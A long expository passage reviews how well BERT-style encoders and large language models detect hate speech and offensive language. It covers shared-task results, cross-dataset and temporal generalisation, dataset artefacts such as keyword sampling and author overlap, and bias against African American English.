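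BERT labelled only 30% of the 142 hate tweets as hate. A forum that removes everything offensive would still catch 132 of them, because BERT labelled most of the others offensive, but a platform that allows swearing and bans hate speech would miss 100. If the hate and offensive classes are merged, the same predictions give a macro F1 of 0.95, slightly above the older network's 0.94.

The logistic regression that Davidson and colleagues built in 2017 did better than BERT on the hate class, with a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of about 0.51. The comparison is loose because the two teams may not have tested on the same tweets, but it gives no sign that BERT had improved the detection of hate speech in particular, as opposed to offensive language in general.

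The confusion matrix for the Waseem dataset gives a similar result, with a macro F1 of 82 and a weighted F1 of 88. The paper reports 88, which matches the weighted score. Racism was the weakest class, with an F1 of 66, because of the 302 tweets that BERT labelled as racist, annotators had labelled 133 as neither racist nor sexist. The recalculation also casts doubt on BERT's five-point lead over the best older system. Mozafari and colleagues reimplemented only some of the older systems, so the scores in their comparison may not all be the same kind of average. If the best older system's 83 is a macro average, it is slightly higher than BERT's 82.

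BERT reached almost 87% with a tenth of the Davidson training data, but this figure may also be a weighted average. If so, it is a poor measure of how well BERT can learn to recognise hate from about 115 examples.

Mozafari and colleagues read through some of the errors and found that the classifier relied heavily on particular slurs and swear words. It missed hate speech that contained none, such as a joke in which a Black student asks whether the library has "colored printers". They also thought some of the apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes, since the annotators had judged slurs without knowing who was speaking or to whom.

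### OffensEval

Researchers who test their own method against older ones have some freedom to choose the data, settings and measure. In a *shared task*, a competition between research teams, the organisers withhold the test set's labels and score every entry in the same way. The largest shared tasks in this field were part of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions.

*SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) reports on the first OffensEval competition, which used 13,240 tweets for training and 860 for testing. Nearly 800 teams signed up and 115 submitted results. The competition had three parts: deciding whether a tweet was offensive, whether an offensive tweet was aimed at anyone, and whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. Many of the insults aimed at groups are hate speech. The scores are macro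 F1, and the CNN and SVM are the organisers' baselines.

| Task | Test tweets | Winner | Best entry using BERT alone | CNN | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive or not | 860 | BERT, 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.690 |
| Targeted or not | 240 | keyword rules, 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.690 | 0.640 |
| Type of target | 213 | BERT, 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.470 | 0.450 |

Seven of the top ten teams in the main task used BERT. The winner fine-tuned BERT-base for two epochs with almost no other changes, a simpler method than Mozafari and colleagues used. It beat the CNN baseline by only three points, and the test set was so small that one percentage point of accuracy is about nine tweets. BERT had a much clearer advantage in identifying the type of target, where it beat the CNN by 19 points. Recognising a target often requires working out who a phrase like "these idiots" refers to, and attention to the whole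 sentence should help with that.

The team that won the middle task used no neural network. It filtered tweets with hand-written rules based on a list of keywords, hashtags and other signs. The same team came 76th in the main task. Its win in the middle task rests on little evidence, because only 27 of the 240 test tweets were untargeted, and macro F1 gives those 27 the same weight as the other 213.

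Scores were much higher the next year, but better models probably account for only part of the increase. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) describes a second OffensEval in five languages. For English, the organisers supplied more than nine million tweets that four models, including BERT, had labelled automatically. The best of 82 teams in the main English task combined several versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and reached a macro F1 of 0.920, compared with 0.829 in 2019.

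The higher scores are more likely due to an easier test set than to the huge training set, which the organisers credit. The winning team used only the text of the training set, for further pre-training, and not its labels. In the test set, people checked the tweets that the automatic process had marked as offensive, but the organisers added 2,500 non-offensive tweets without checking them by hand. These make up almost two thirds of the test set, and tweets that earlier models have sorted as harmless are likely to be easy for later models too.

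The 2020 results also suggest that the choice of encoder matters little. The next 58 teams were all within two points of the winner, and most of the leading ones used some combination of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. BERT-type models won the main task in all five languages. But in Danish, which had fewer than 3,000 training comments, a system without a neural network came sixth, scoring 0.774 against the winner's 0.812.

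### HatEval

HatEval 2019 is closer to hate speech detection proper, because it covered only hatred of immigrants or women. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) reports 69 entries for the main English task. The top entry, with a macro F1 of 0.651, was an SVM that used tweet vectors from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a pre-trained model that the team did not fine-tune. The runner-up scored 0.571, and a system built on a BERT-like model trained on 50 million tweets came fourth with 0.535. About half the entries failed to beat the organisers' baseline, an SVM that used only weighted word counts and scored 0.451.

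Scores in the main Spanish task were much closer. Two SVMs tied for first place at 0.730, and a BERT model adapted to tweets from the same period scored 0.729. HatEval also had a harder task, in which systems had to identify whether a tweet was hateful, whether it targeted an individual and whether it was aggressive. An answer counted only if all three parts were correct. No English entry beat a baseline that gave every tweet the most common label, which was right 58% of the time.

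Basile and colleagues found that the three best systems all misclassified 569 of 2,971 English tweets. Of these errors, 507 were false positives, tweets that the systems flagged but the annotators considered harmless. They made up roughly 29% of all the harmless tweets in the test set. One was an affectionate tweet about the writer's mother, who had jokingly called herself a rude name. The hateful tweets that the systems missed were often less direct, such as one claiming that no one in a migrant detention centre was innocent.

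The 2019 HatEval results may be poor partly because the training and test data differed. The organisers took most of their training tweets about women from earlier competitions, and classifiers generally do worse on posts collected in another way. Because the results were so poor, it is hard to tell whether the winning method was better or just less sensitive to the difference in data. HatEval does show that fine-tuning a larger encoder does not guarantee a better classifier.

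### Encoders and prompted LLMs

Developers can use an LLM as a classifier without further training. In *zero-shot* prompting, the LLM receives instructions and the post to classify. In *few-shot* prompting, it also receives some labelled examples. Girón and colleagues describe zero-shot prompting as common in real content moderation. It is attractive because a moderator can change the definition of hate speech by rewriting a paragraph, whereas an encoder needs new labelled posts and fine-tuning again.

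Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, compared fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with LLMs that were only prompted. The task was detecting toxicity, which they define as covering hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. They had six students relabel about 11,500 posts from five existing datasets, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on around 10,000 of these, and tested all the models on 982 others. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from the published precision and recall and the share of toxic posts in the test set, 47%.

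| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 23% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 21% |
| o4-mini | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 33% |
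| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 41% |
| Perspective API | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 75% |

RoBERTa narrowly had the best result. One point of accuracy is about ten posts, and o4-mini had the same F1. The models differ more in the kinds of errors they make. The LLMs caught more toxic posts than RoBERTa but also flagged many more harmless ones. Atil and colleagues consider the high recall an advantage because they regard a missed toxic post as the worse error, though people whose harmless posts are removed might disagree.

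Asking the LLMs to reason step by step before answering generally did not help. It lowered the F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.77 to 0.70 and that of GPT-4o from 0.77 to 0.72, mainly because they missed more toxic posts. The encoders also did better than the LLMs on related tasks. BERT was slightly ahead of GPT-4o in naming the specific group a post was about (F1 of 0.72 against 0.70), and SpanBERT, a BERT variant trained to predict stretches of text, was ahead in marking the toxic words (0.70 against 0.65).

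The encoders had an important advantage in this comparison because they had learned from thousands of posts labelled by the same six students. An LLM might apply a reasonable definition of toxicity and still lose points where the students judged posts differently. The students often disagreed with each other, and their agreement on toxicity was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The test is also unusual in that GPT-3, an older LLM, wrote about 40% of the posts. The models' accuracy was about 20 points higher on these than on posts by people.

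None of the LLMs in that test is current. Zhang and colleagues tested a newer set in November 2026 and removed the encoders' advantage by fine-tuning them only on machine-generated posts. On four existing benchmarks, DeBERTaV3 had an average F1 of 77.5%, compared with 78.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 78.9% for Qwen3-32B and 81.1% for Llama-3.1-70B. Cardiff-RoBERTa, an existing RoBERTa classifier for hate speech, reached 78.5%. So an encoder was about as accurate as two much newer LLMs with many times more parameters. Llama-3.1-70B was clearly ahead but was the oldest of the three LLMs, which suggests that general progress in LLMs does not directly raise scores on these benchmarks. Disagreement over the labels may limit how high any model can score.

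Evidence on few-shot prompting is mixed. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that labelled examples raised GPT-3.5's F1 from 0.67 to 0.86 on Urdu posts written in Latin letters. In the test by Atil and colleagues, examples improved toxicity detection only for GPT-4o, and only when it received at least three. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that every few-shot prompt did worse than the zero-shot one for an LLM with 4 billion parameters. Examples may help most where the language or the labelling rules are unfamiliar to the model, but these studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

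### Fine-tuned LLMs

Fine-tuning an LLM on labelled posts can also improve it a great deal. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter model on many harmful-content datasets raised its score on a 2018 test of misogyny detection from 59.8 to 81.0. When the researchers left that dataset out of the training data, the score was still 78.4. Most of the gain therefore came from learning the general task rather than that dataset's labels.

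A comparison of encoders and LLMs is fairest when both are trained on the same posts. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* made such a comparison in March 2026 with RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3, Google's Gemma-7B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and a classifier based on weighted word counts. Each neural model was trained for 10 epochs on 80% of a dataset. The table gives macro F1 on the 10% kept for testing, without the extra techniques the study also tried.

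| Dataset | Word counts | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3 | Gemma-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab and Reddit | 0.874 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.842 | 0.912 |
| Stormfront | 0.558 | 0.811 | 0.802 | 0.733 | 0.815 |
| Hate Corpus (implicit hate) | 0.412 | 0.480 | 0.487 | 0.490 | 0.483 |
| All three merged | 0.777 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

The study concludes that gpt-oss-20b is the most effective model, but its lead is tiny. On Stormfront it was 93.2% accurate and RoBERTa 93.1%, a difference of about one sentence in a test set of roughly 1,100. The study used a single random split, so leads of this size could easily be due to chance. Gemma-7B did worse than both encoders on every dataset except the Hate Corpus, even though it is larger.

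None of the models learned much from the Hate Corpus, which consists of tweets from US extremist groups. About 24% of the tweets are labelled "implicit hate", which is hate expressed through hints, irony or stereotypes. If all the others are treated as one class, a program that never flagged anything would be about 76% accurate. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, was 75.7% accurate. AUC values, which should be 0.5 for random guessing, ranged from 0.31 to 0.59. An AUC of 0.31 means the classifier tended to rank tweets in the wrong order, which may point to a problem with the data or the evaluation.

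gpt-oss-20b had a lower AUC than RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 on all four datasets. On the merged data, its AUC was 0.858 and RoBERTa's was 0.918. These figures may understate how well gpt-oss-20b ranks posts. Its AUC is close to its macro F1 on most of the datasets, as would be expected if the researchers had calculated AUC from the model's final yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. The gap therefore may not mean that RoBERTa is the better choice for a platform that wants to adjust its threshold.

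The study's most striking result also needs caution. After the researchers added altered copies of the training posts, the word-count classifier reached 98.2% accuracy on Stormfront, more than any neural model. Its macro F1 was also 0.982, and the two measures matched on the other three datasets as well. Accuracy and macro F1 normally match when both classes are the same size, but matching on all four datasets would be unlikely if the test sets were imbalanced. The classifier's test data may therefore have included the altered copies, even though the paper describes using them only for training.

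### Cost and speed

With accuracy this close, a platform may choose between the models on cost. RoBERTa has 125 million parameters and gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion, 160 times as many. That ratio overstates the difference in computation, since gpt-oss-20b uses only part of its network for each token. But a prompted LLM must process the instructions with every post, and a reasoning model such as o4-mini generates many more tokens before it answers. An encoder processes only the post and produces its scores in one pass.

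Developers usually fine-tune every parameter of an encoder. Doing the same with a large LLM takes far more memory, so researchers often train only a small set of its parameters. Girón and colleagues used this method for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but fine-tuned their encoders and small LLMs in full.

Zhang and colleagues found that DeBERTaV3, with 184 million parameters, was faster and cheaper to run locally than the LLMs they tested. Few of the other comparisons measure speed or cost. Atil and colleagues compare only accuracy, and the March 2026 study gives parameter counts but no running times or prices. An encoder is likely to be cheaper for a platform that checks millions of posts a day and has suitable labelled data. For a small forum with no labelled posts, paying annotators could easily cost more than prompting an LLM.

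### What studies report

*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies published between 2017 and 2025. Of these studies, 55.4% used LLMs or other transformer models, the family that includes BERT and RoBERTa, and 44.6% gave information about computing costs. Only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate, which every model failed to detect on the Hate Corpus.

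Only 20 of the 56 studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of bias or fairness. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies. Most of the studies therefore report how often a classifier was wrong without showing whose posts it misclassified.

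## Why accuracy falls on data from elsewhere

Most published scores for hate speech classifiers come from tests in which researchers split one dataset at random into training and test posts. Both sets share the same definition of hate, search terms, time period and often the same authors. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and score it on another with no further training, which removes these advantages.

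Girón and colleagues ran such tests on four encoders in February 2026. They trained each encoder on one of three datasets at a time: Measuring Hate Speech, a large collection of social media comments; HateXplain, whose annotators also marked the reasons for their labels; and the Stormfront forum posts. They then tested it on the other two, on a small dataset called ETHOS, and on HateCheck. The table gives AUC.

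| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | same dataset | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.877 |
| | four others, average | 0.742 | 0.738 | 0.778 | 0.751 |
| HateXplain | same dataset | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.149 | 0.859 |
| | four others, average | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.288 | 0.680 |
| Stormfront | same dataset | 0.845 | 0.890 | 0.615 | 0.856 |
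| | four others, average | 0.665 | 0.751 | 0.500 | 0.694 |

BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT lost between 0.13 and 0.18 in AUC each time. DeBERTa's results are not usable, because its AUC of 0.149 on HateXplain is far worse than chance. Reversing its ranking would give 0.851 there and 0.712 elsewhere, close to the other encoders, so an error may have inverted the scores or labels. DeBERTa also did poorly on Stormfront, even after training on that dataset.

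Differences in test set difficulty could explain part of the drop in these averages, but scores also drop when the test set stays the same. On HateXplain's test posts, RoBERTa scored 0.873 after training on HateXplain, 0.725 after training on Measuring Hate Speech and 0.708 after training on Stormfront.

### Different definitions

A classifier can learn one dataset's definition correctly and still score low on another dataset, as BERT did on OffensEval after learning HatEval's much narrower definition. More training data labelled by HatEval's definition would not have helped.

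The same word can mean different things in two datasets. In OffensEval, an offensive tweet is "targeted" if it is aimed at anyone at all, and 88% of the examples are. In HatEval, a tweet must be aimed at an individual, and about half are. The August 2026 study *From Specialization to Generalization* treated these as the same task when it fine-tuned an LLM on many datasets. Without fine-tuning, the LLM averaged 33.3 on two HatEval tasks, including this one. Fine-tuning on the other datasets lowered the average to 29.3, while adding HatEval's own training data raised it to 80.0.

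### Keyword sampling

Collecting data by keyword search can make harmless words look like signs of abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined this in *Detection of Abusive Language* using FastText, a simple classifier based on word vectors, not BERT. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". The searches had returned many sexist tweets about women as football commentators, but few harmless tweets about sport.

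A FastText classifier trained on the dataset flagged 70% of 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport", although at most 5% were abusive. Names of social groups can become misleading cues in the same way.

These words also raised the classifier's score on the original dataset. Removing 25 of them lowered its macro F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

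Wiegand and colleagues then trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, after merging all types of abuse into one class to reduce differences in labelling. The table shows macro F1 for three of their six datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on Founta | Tested on Wikipedia | Tested on Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 87.3 | 84.7 | 64.8 |
| Wikipedia | 85.8 | 88.2 | 60.3 |
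| Waseem and Hovy | 60.9 | 61.2 | 80.5 |

Classifiers transferred well between the Founta and Wikipedia datasets, which come from different websites but both started from random samples. Transfer was poor between the Founta and Waseem datasets, even though both come from Twitter. Keyword sampling in the Waseem data is probably not the only reason. At least 76% of the abusive posts in the Founta data contain an openly abusive word, compared with 44% in the Waseem data, so more of the abuse in the Waseem data is hard to recognise.

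### Few authors

If one person wrote most of the hateful posts, a classifier can do well by recognising that person's style and favourite topics. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that one user had written 44% of the sexist tweets in their copy of the Waseem and Hovy data, and another 96% of the racist ones. They calculated that a program that only identified these two users and labelled everyone else's tweets as harmless would reach an F1 of 87%.

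Two neural networks that predate BERT had published F1 scores of 93% and 94% on this dataset. Retesting showed that evaluation mistakes had inflated both scores, even before author overlap was considered.

The first network's developers trained its word vectors on the whole labelled dataset, including the test tweets. When Arango and colleagues trained the vectors on only the training tweets, the network's macro F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1.

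The other team had made three copies of each hateful tweet to balance the classes, and only then split the data. If 15% of the copies go into the test set at random, the chance that a given test copy has at least one twin in the training set is

1 − 0.15² = 0.98

Copying tweets before the split meant the network could get nearly all the hateful test tweets right by memorising them. When tweets were copied only after the split, macro F1 fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

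Next, Arango and colleagues made sure that no user's tweets appeared in both the training and test sets. Macro F1 fell to 43.9 for the first network and 34.9 for the second, and F1 on the hateful class alone was 23.5 and 6.7. This test is unusually harsh because, in such a lopsided dataset, separating the users also separates most of the topics. But it shows that the networks had learned little that applied to other people's hate speech. The BERT scores that Mozafari and colleagues reported on the enlarged Waseem data may be inflated in the same way, since balancing the classes, as their split did, does not prevent the same users from appearing in both sets.

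As a remedy, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and added hateful tweets from the Davidson data. They then tested both networks on HatEval. With half as much training data, F1 on the hateful class rose from about 21 to 52.8 for the first network and 62.3 for the second. These scores are modest, because about 42% of the HatEval tweets in this test were hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would score 59. The second network flagged 67.5% of the harmless tweets. Macro F1, which penalises such false positives, rose only from about 47 to 51.6 for the first network and 54.1 for the second.

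### Change over time

Classifiers often do much worse on posts written long before or after their training data, as *HALTT* (2026) notes. Posts can change gradually, as new slang spreads, or suddenly. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) reports that in a related task, classifying opinions about vaccines, the performance of older classifiers dropped by about 20% in early 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic changed the discussion.

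*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared random splits of datasets with splits by date, which put the oldest 70% of posts in the training set and the newest 15% in the test set. On the Waseem and Hovy data, which span almost three years, RoBERTa's macro F1 was 83.3 with the random split and 66.3 with the split by date. On the Founta data, which cover ten days, the score barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.0.

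The main reason seems to be new topics, not the passage of time itself. Most abusive tweets in the later part of the Waseem data were about the cooking show "My Kitchen Rules", which the earlier tweets hardly mentioned. A RoBERTa model already trained on 11 other abuse datasets caught 84% of abusive tweets with the random split and only 40% with the split by date. It often missed attacks that named a contestant and contained no word related to gender. In contrast, BERT's score fell by less than one point on a Chinese dataset of posts about sexism that spanned eight years. The posts were found by searching for general terms like "feminism", not for particular events.

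When Jin and colleagues removed topic words from the Waseem data, the gap between the two splits narrowed from 12.9 points to 9.7, so much of the gap has some other cause. One possible cause is that a split by date can also separate the users who wrote most of the abuse.

LLMs may also lose accuracy on newer posts, even though they were trained on more recent text. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of RoBERTa, on Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 for 2017 to 0.603 for 2022.

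Most of that fall may be due to a rise in the share of harmless posts in the test data. One small model never labelled a post as hateful, so its F1 on the harmless class implies that about 50% of posts were harmless in 2017 and 71% in 2022. Even if GPT-4o had kept the same recall and false positive rate, this change would have lowered its F1 on hateful posts to about 0.635.

A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing pairs of sentences. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word, without changing whether the sentence was hateful. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of the pairs, compared with 3.5% for the most stable of the four RoBERTa classifiers.

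### Ten questions instead of one

Girón and colleagues tried to reduce the drop between datasets with a method called xList-Hate. An LLM never decides whether a post is hate speech. Instead, it answers ten yes-or-no questions, each in a separate request:

1. Does the post target a protected group or a member of one?
2. Is it hostile or derogatory towards them?
3. Does it contain a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
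5. Does it blame the group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten or wish harm?
8. Does it encourage or endorse violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, as opposed to quoting or mocking it?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

The answers form a list of ten ones and zeros. A decision tree, a series of if-then rules, learns from a labelled dataset which combinations count as hate. One path through the tree might be "contains a slur, the writer endorses it, threatens harm". Because the tree's only input is the ten answers, it cannot learn that "football" is a sign of sexism. It can still adapt to a dataset's definition of hate by giving some answers more weight than others.

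The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning. Each figure is the mean AUC over the three training datasets.

| Model and method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.860 | 0.698 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.878 | 0.733 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ten questions | 0.841 | 0.855 |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.923 | 0.792 |
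| Mistral 24B, ten questions | 0.869 | 0.887 |

With the ten questions, both LLMs scored slightly higher on the other datasets than on their own, because ETHOS and HateCheck were easier for them. A fairer comparison includes only the three datasets used for both training and testing. On these, RoBERTa's score fell by an average of 0.126 when it had trained on a different dataset. With the ten questions, Mistral's score fell by 0.029 and Gemma's by 0.012, which are drops about 77% and 90% smaller than RoBERTa's.

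A smaller drop does not always mean a higher score. Fine-tuned Gemma scored higher on the other datasets than Gemma with the ten questions, 0.877 against 0.855, and both scored far higher than the encoders. Much of the improvement over BERT therefore comes from using an LLM. The questions helped Mistral more, mainly because its fine-tuned version scored very poorly on other datasets after training on HateXplain. The questions also make the method slow, with Mistral taking 1.2 seconds per post on one GPU.

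A model that transfers well can still give wrong answers. Girón and colleagues describe a post that their method flagged, partly for containing a racial slur, although annotators had labelled it harmless. The researchers call that label a clear mistake. But the post appears to be in AAE and uses a form of the N-word common among Black speakers, so the annotators may have been right.

### Training on many datasets

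Another approach is to train on so many datasets that no single one dominates. *From Specialization to Generalization* fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of the LLM Qwen3 on 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples in total. The researchers then repeated the training nine times, each time leaving out the training data of one test dataset. Over 17 tasks, the average score was 50.4 without fine-tuning, 56.4 when the test dataset's training data was left out and 70.3 when it was included.

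Less than a third of the gain therefore carried over to an unfamiliar dataset, although most of it did on the misogyny test. The overall share was low partly because some of the left-out tasks used categories that no other dataset had. On the 11 tasks that did have a counterpart in another dataset, the three averages were 56.0, 63.7 and 70.2, so about half of the gain carried over. Even very broad training did not fully replace examples labelled under the target dataset's own rules.

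### A random day on Twitter

All these tests use datasets in which hate is far more common than on a real platform. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead built *HateDay* from random samples of all tweets posted on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

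They tested publicly available classifiers, two small LLMs, and Perspective API's score for identity attacks. They measured *average precision*, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Its mean across all models, languages and countries was 9.4% on the random tweets and 40% on existing research datasets. Some of this gap arises because precision falls when hate is rare, even if the classifier recognises it equally well. A random ranking would score about 0.7% on the random tweets.

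The next table shows the model that did best on the random tweets in each language.

| Language | Best model | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Perspective API | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | Perspective API | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | public classifier | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | Perspective API | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | Perspective API | 65.5% | 11.1% |
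| Arabic | Perspective API | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| English | Perspective API | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Turkish | Perspective API | 31.4% | 6.5% |

The five European languages averaged 23.1% and the other three 9.3%. English did badly even though it has by far the most labelled data. The best result for tweets from the United States was 12.3%, compared with 42.9% for India and 30.9% for Nigeria. These figures are uncertain because the samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India.

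Tonneau and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of labelled data and performance. Models performed better where research datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). In India, much of the hate was directed at Muslims, a common subject of research. Much of the hate in English and German was political, a type that few datasets cover.

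Different definitions of hate speech partly explain this. Their annotators counted "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but political parties are not a protected group under many definitions, and a classifier trained with one of those definitions should not flag it. The Nigerian result also suggests that definitions matter, because the best classifier there had been trained with a definition that Tonneau and colleagues partly reused for their own labels.

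The classifiers also gave high scores to tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Other false positives were tweets that quoted hate speech to criticise it.

### Languages with little labelled data

Training on English may even reduce accuracy in other languages. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, the LLM fine-tuned on all the English data generally classified posts in other languages worse than before fine-tuning. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset mostly avoided this loss.

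Labelled posts in the language itself seem to help more. Zubair (2025), in *Hate Speech Classification in Roman Urdu*, studied Urdu written in Latin letters, which has no standard spelling, so the word for "good" may appear as "acha" or "achaa". Zubair compared prompting alone with several ways of training on a labelled dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments. Prompting sometimes worked very well, but fine-tuning a small share of an LLM's parameters gave the best results overall. The dataset was small and had few toxic comments, so the ranking might change with more data.

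## Why posts in African American English are flagged more often

Error rates also differ between varieties of English. African American English (AAE) has its own vocabulary and grammar. For example, "finna" means "about to", and "he be working out" means that he works out regularly. Classifiers trained on the usual datasets flag tweets in AAE more often than tweets in White-aligned English, typically about twice as often. This happens with logistic regression, older neural networks and BERT, partly because of how researchers collected the training tweets and partly because of how annotators judged them.

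### How researchers identify AAE

Twitter does not record its users' dialect, so most of these studies infer it with a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor published in 2016. Davidson and colleagues describe the method in their 2019 study of racial bias. Blodgett's team collected US tweets with location data and matched each one to census counts of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the small area it came from. The model learned which words were typical of each group's areas. It uses only the words of a new tweet to estimate how much of the language belongs to each group.

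A simplified version with two groups and invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose "finna" makes up 8 of every 100,000 words in Black-aligned language and 1 of every 100,000 in White-aligned language. If both kinds of language are equally likely to begin with, the probability that a given "finna" is Black-aligned is

8 / (8 + 1) = 0.89

The other words in the tweet then raise or lower the estimate. Researchers usually keep only the clear cases. Davidson and colleagues selected users whose tweets averaged at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% White-aligned language. This gave them 1.1 million AAE tweets and 14.5 million White-aligned ones.

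Tweets with high AAE estimates contain spellings and grammar that linguists recognise as AAE, but the model that produces these estimates cannot separate dialect from topic. In Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025), two sample tweets with no distinctive grammar receive high scores. One, which consists only of the abbreviation "Smh" ("shaking my head"), scores 0.90 for AAE, and the other, a cheer for the University of Alabama's football team, scores 0.975 for White-aligned English.

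The estimates are also a poor guide to an author's race, because many African Americans do not tweet in AAE and many other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared the model's estimates with the race users reported in a survey and found a correlation of only 0.21 between AAE and being African American.

### Bias in the training data

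Sap and colleagues first tested for a link between dialect and the annotators' labels by calculating the correlation between each tweet's estimated share of AAE and each label in two datasets.

| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues (2017) | hate | −0.057 |
| | offensive | 0.420 |
| | neither | −0.414 |
| Founta and colleagues | hateful | 0.141 |
| | abusive | 0.355 |
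| | spam | −0.102 |
| | normal | −0.307 |

AAE correlates mainly with the labels for rude language, and hardly at all with the hate speech label in the Davidson data. In the Founta data, its weak correlation with the hate label fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing the N-word spelled with a final "a", a form many Black speakers use in a friendly sense. No other word had a comparable effect on any of the correlations.

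Keyword sampling could link African American English (AAE) to abusive labels even if every label were correct. Davidson and colleagues (2019) explain that AAE is over-represented in the 2017 dataset because some Hatebase terms that are common in AAE appeared on Twitter much more often than the others. An AAE tweet about breakfast would enter the dataset only if it contained a Hatebase term.

A classifier trained on such data can treat harmless AAE words as signs of abuse, just as one trained on the Waseem and Hovy data did with "football". If annotators labelled 180 of 200 tweets containing "finna" as offensive because of some other word, the classifier would probably give a higher score to "finna eat breakfast", even though nobody judged "finna" itself offensive.

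Perspective API's scores suggest that the correlation between AAE and toxicity scores depends heavily on how tweets are sampled. Sap and colleagues found a correlation of 0.310 in the Davidson data and 0.453 in the Founta data, but only 0.056 in 100,000 random tweets from Blodgett's collection. Random tweets contain less abuse, which by itself could weaken the correlation, but the AAE in the hate speech datasets is clearly not typical.

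### What the annotators contribute

Annotators may also misjudge AAE because they see a tweet without knowing who wrote it or for whom. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of crowdworkers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. All three groups answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the results for AAE tweets, with "no" counted as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

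| What workers saw | "Yes", offensive to someone | Mean, offensive to someone | Mean, offensive to me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 0.25 |

Both kinds of information lowered workers' ratings of posts as offensive to someone by a fifth, but only information about race significantly changed what workers found offensive themselves.

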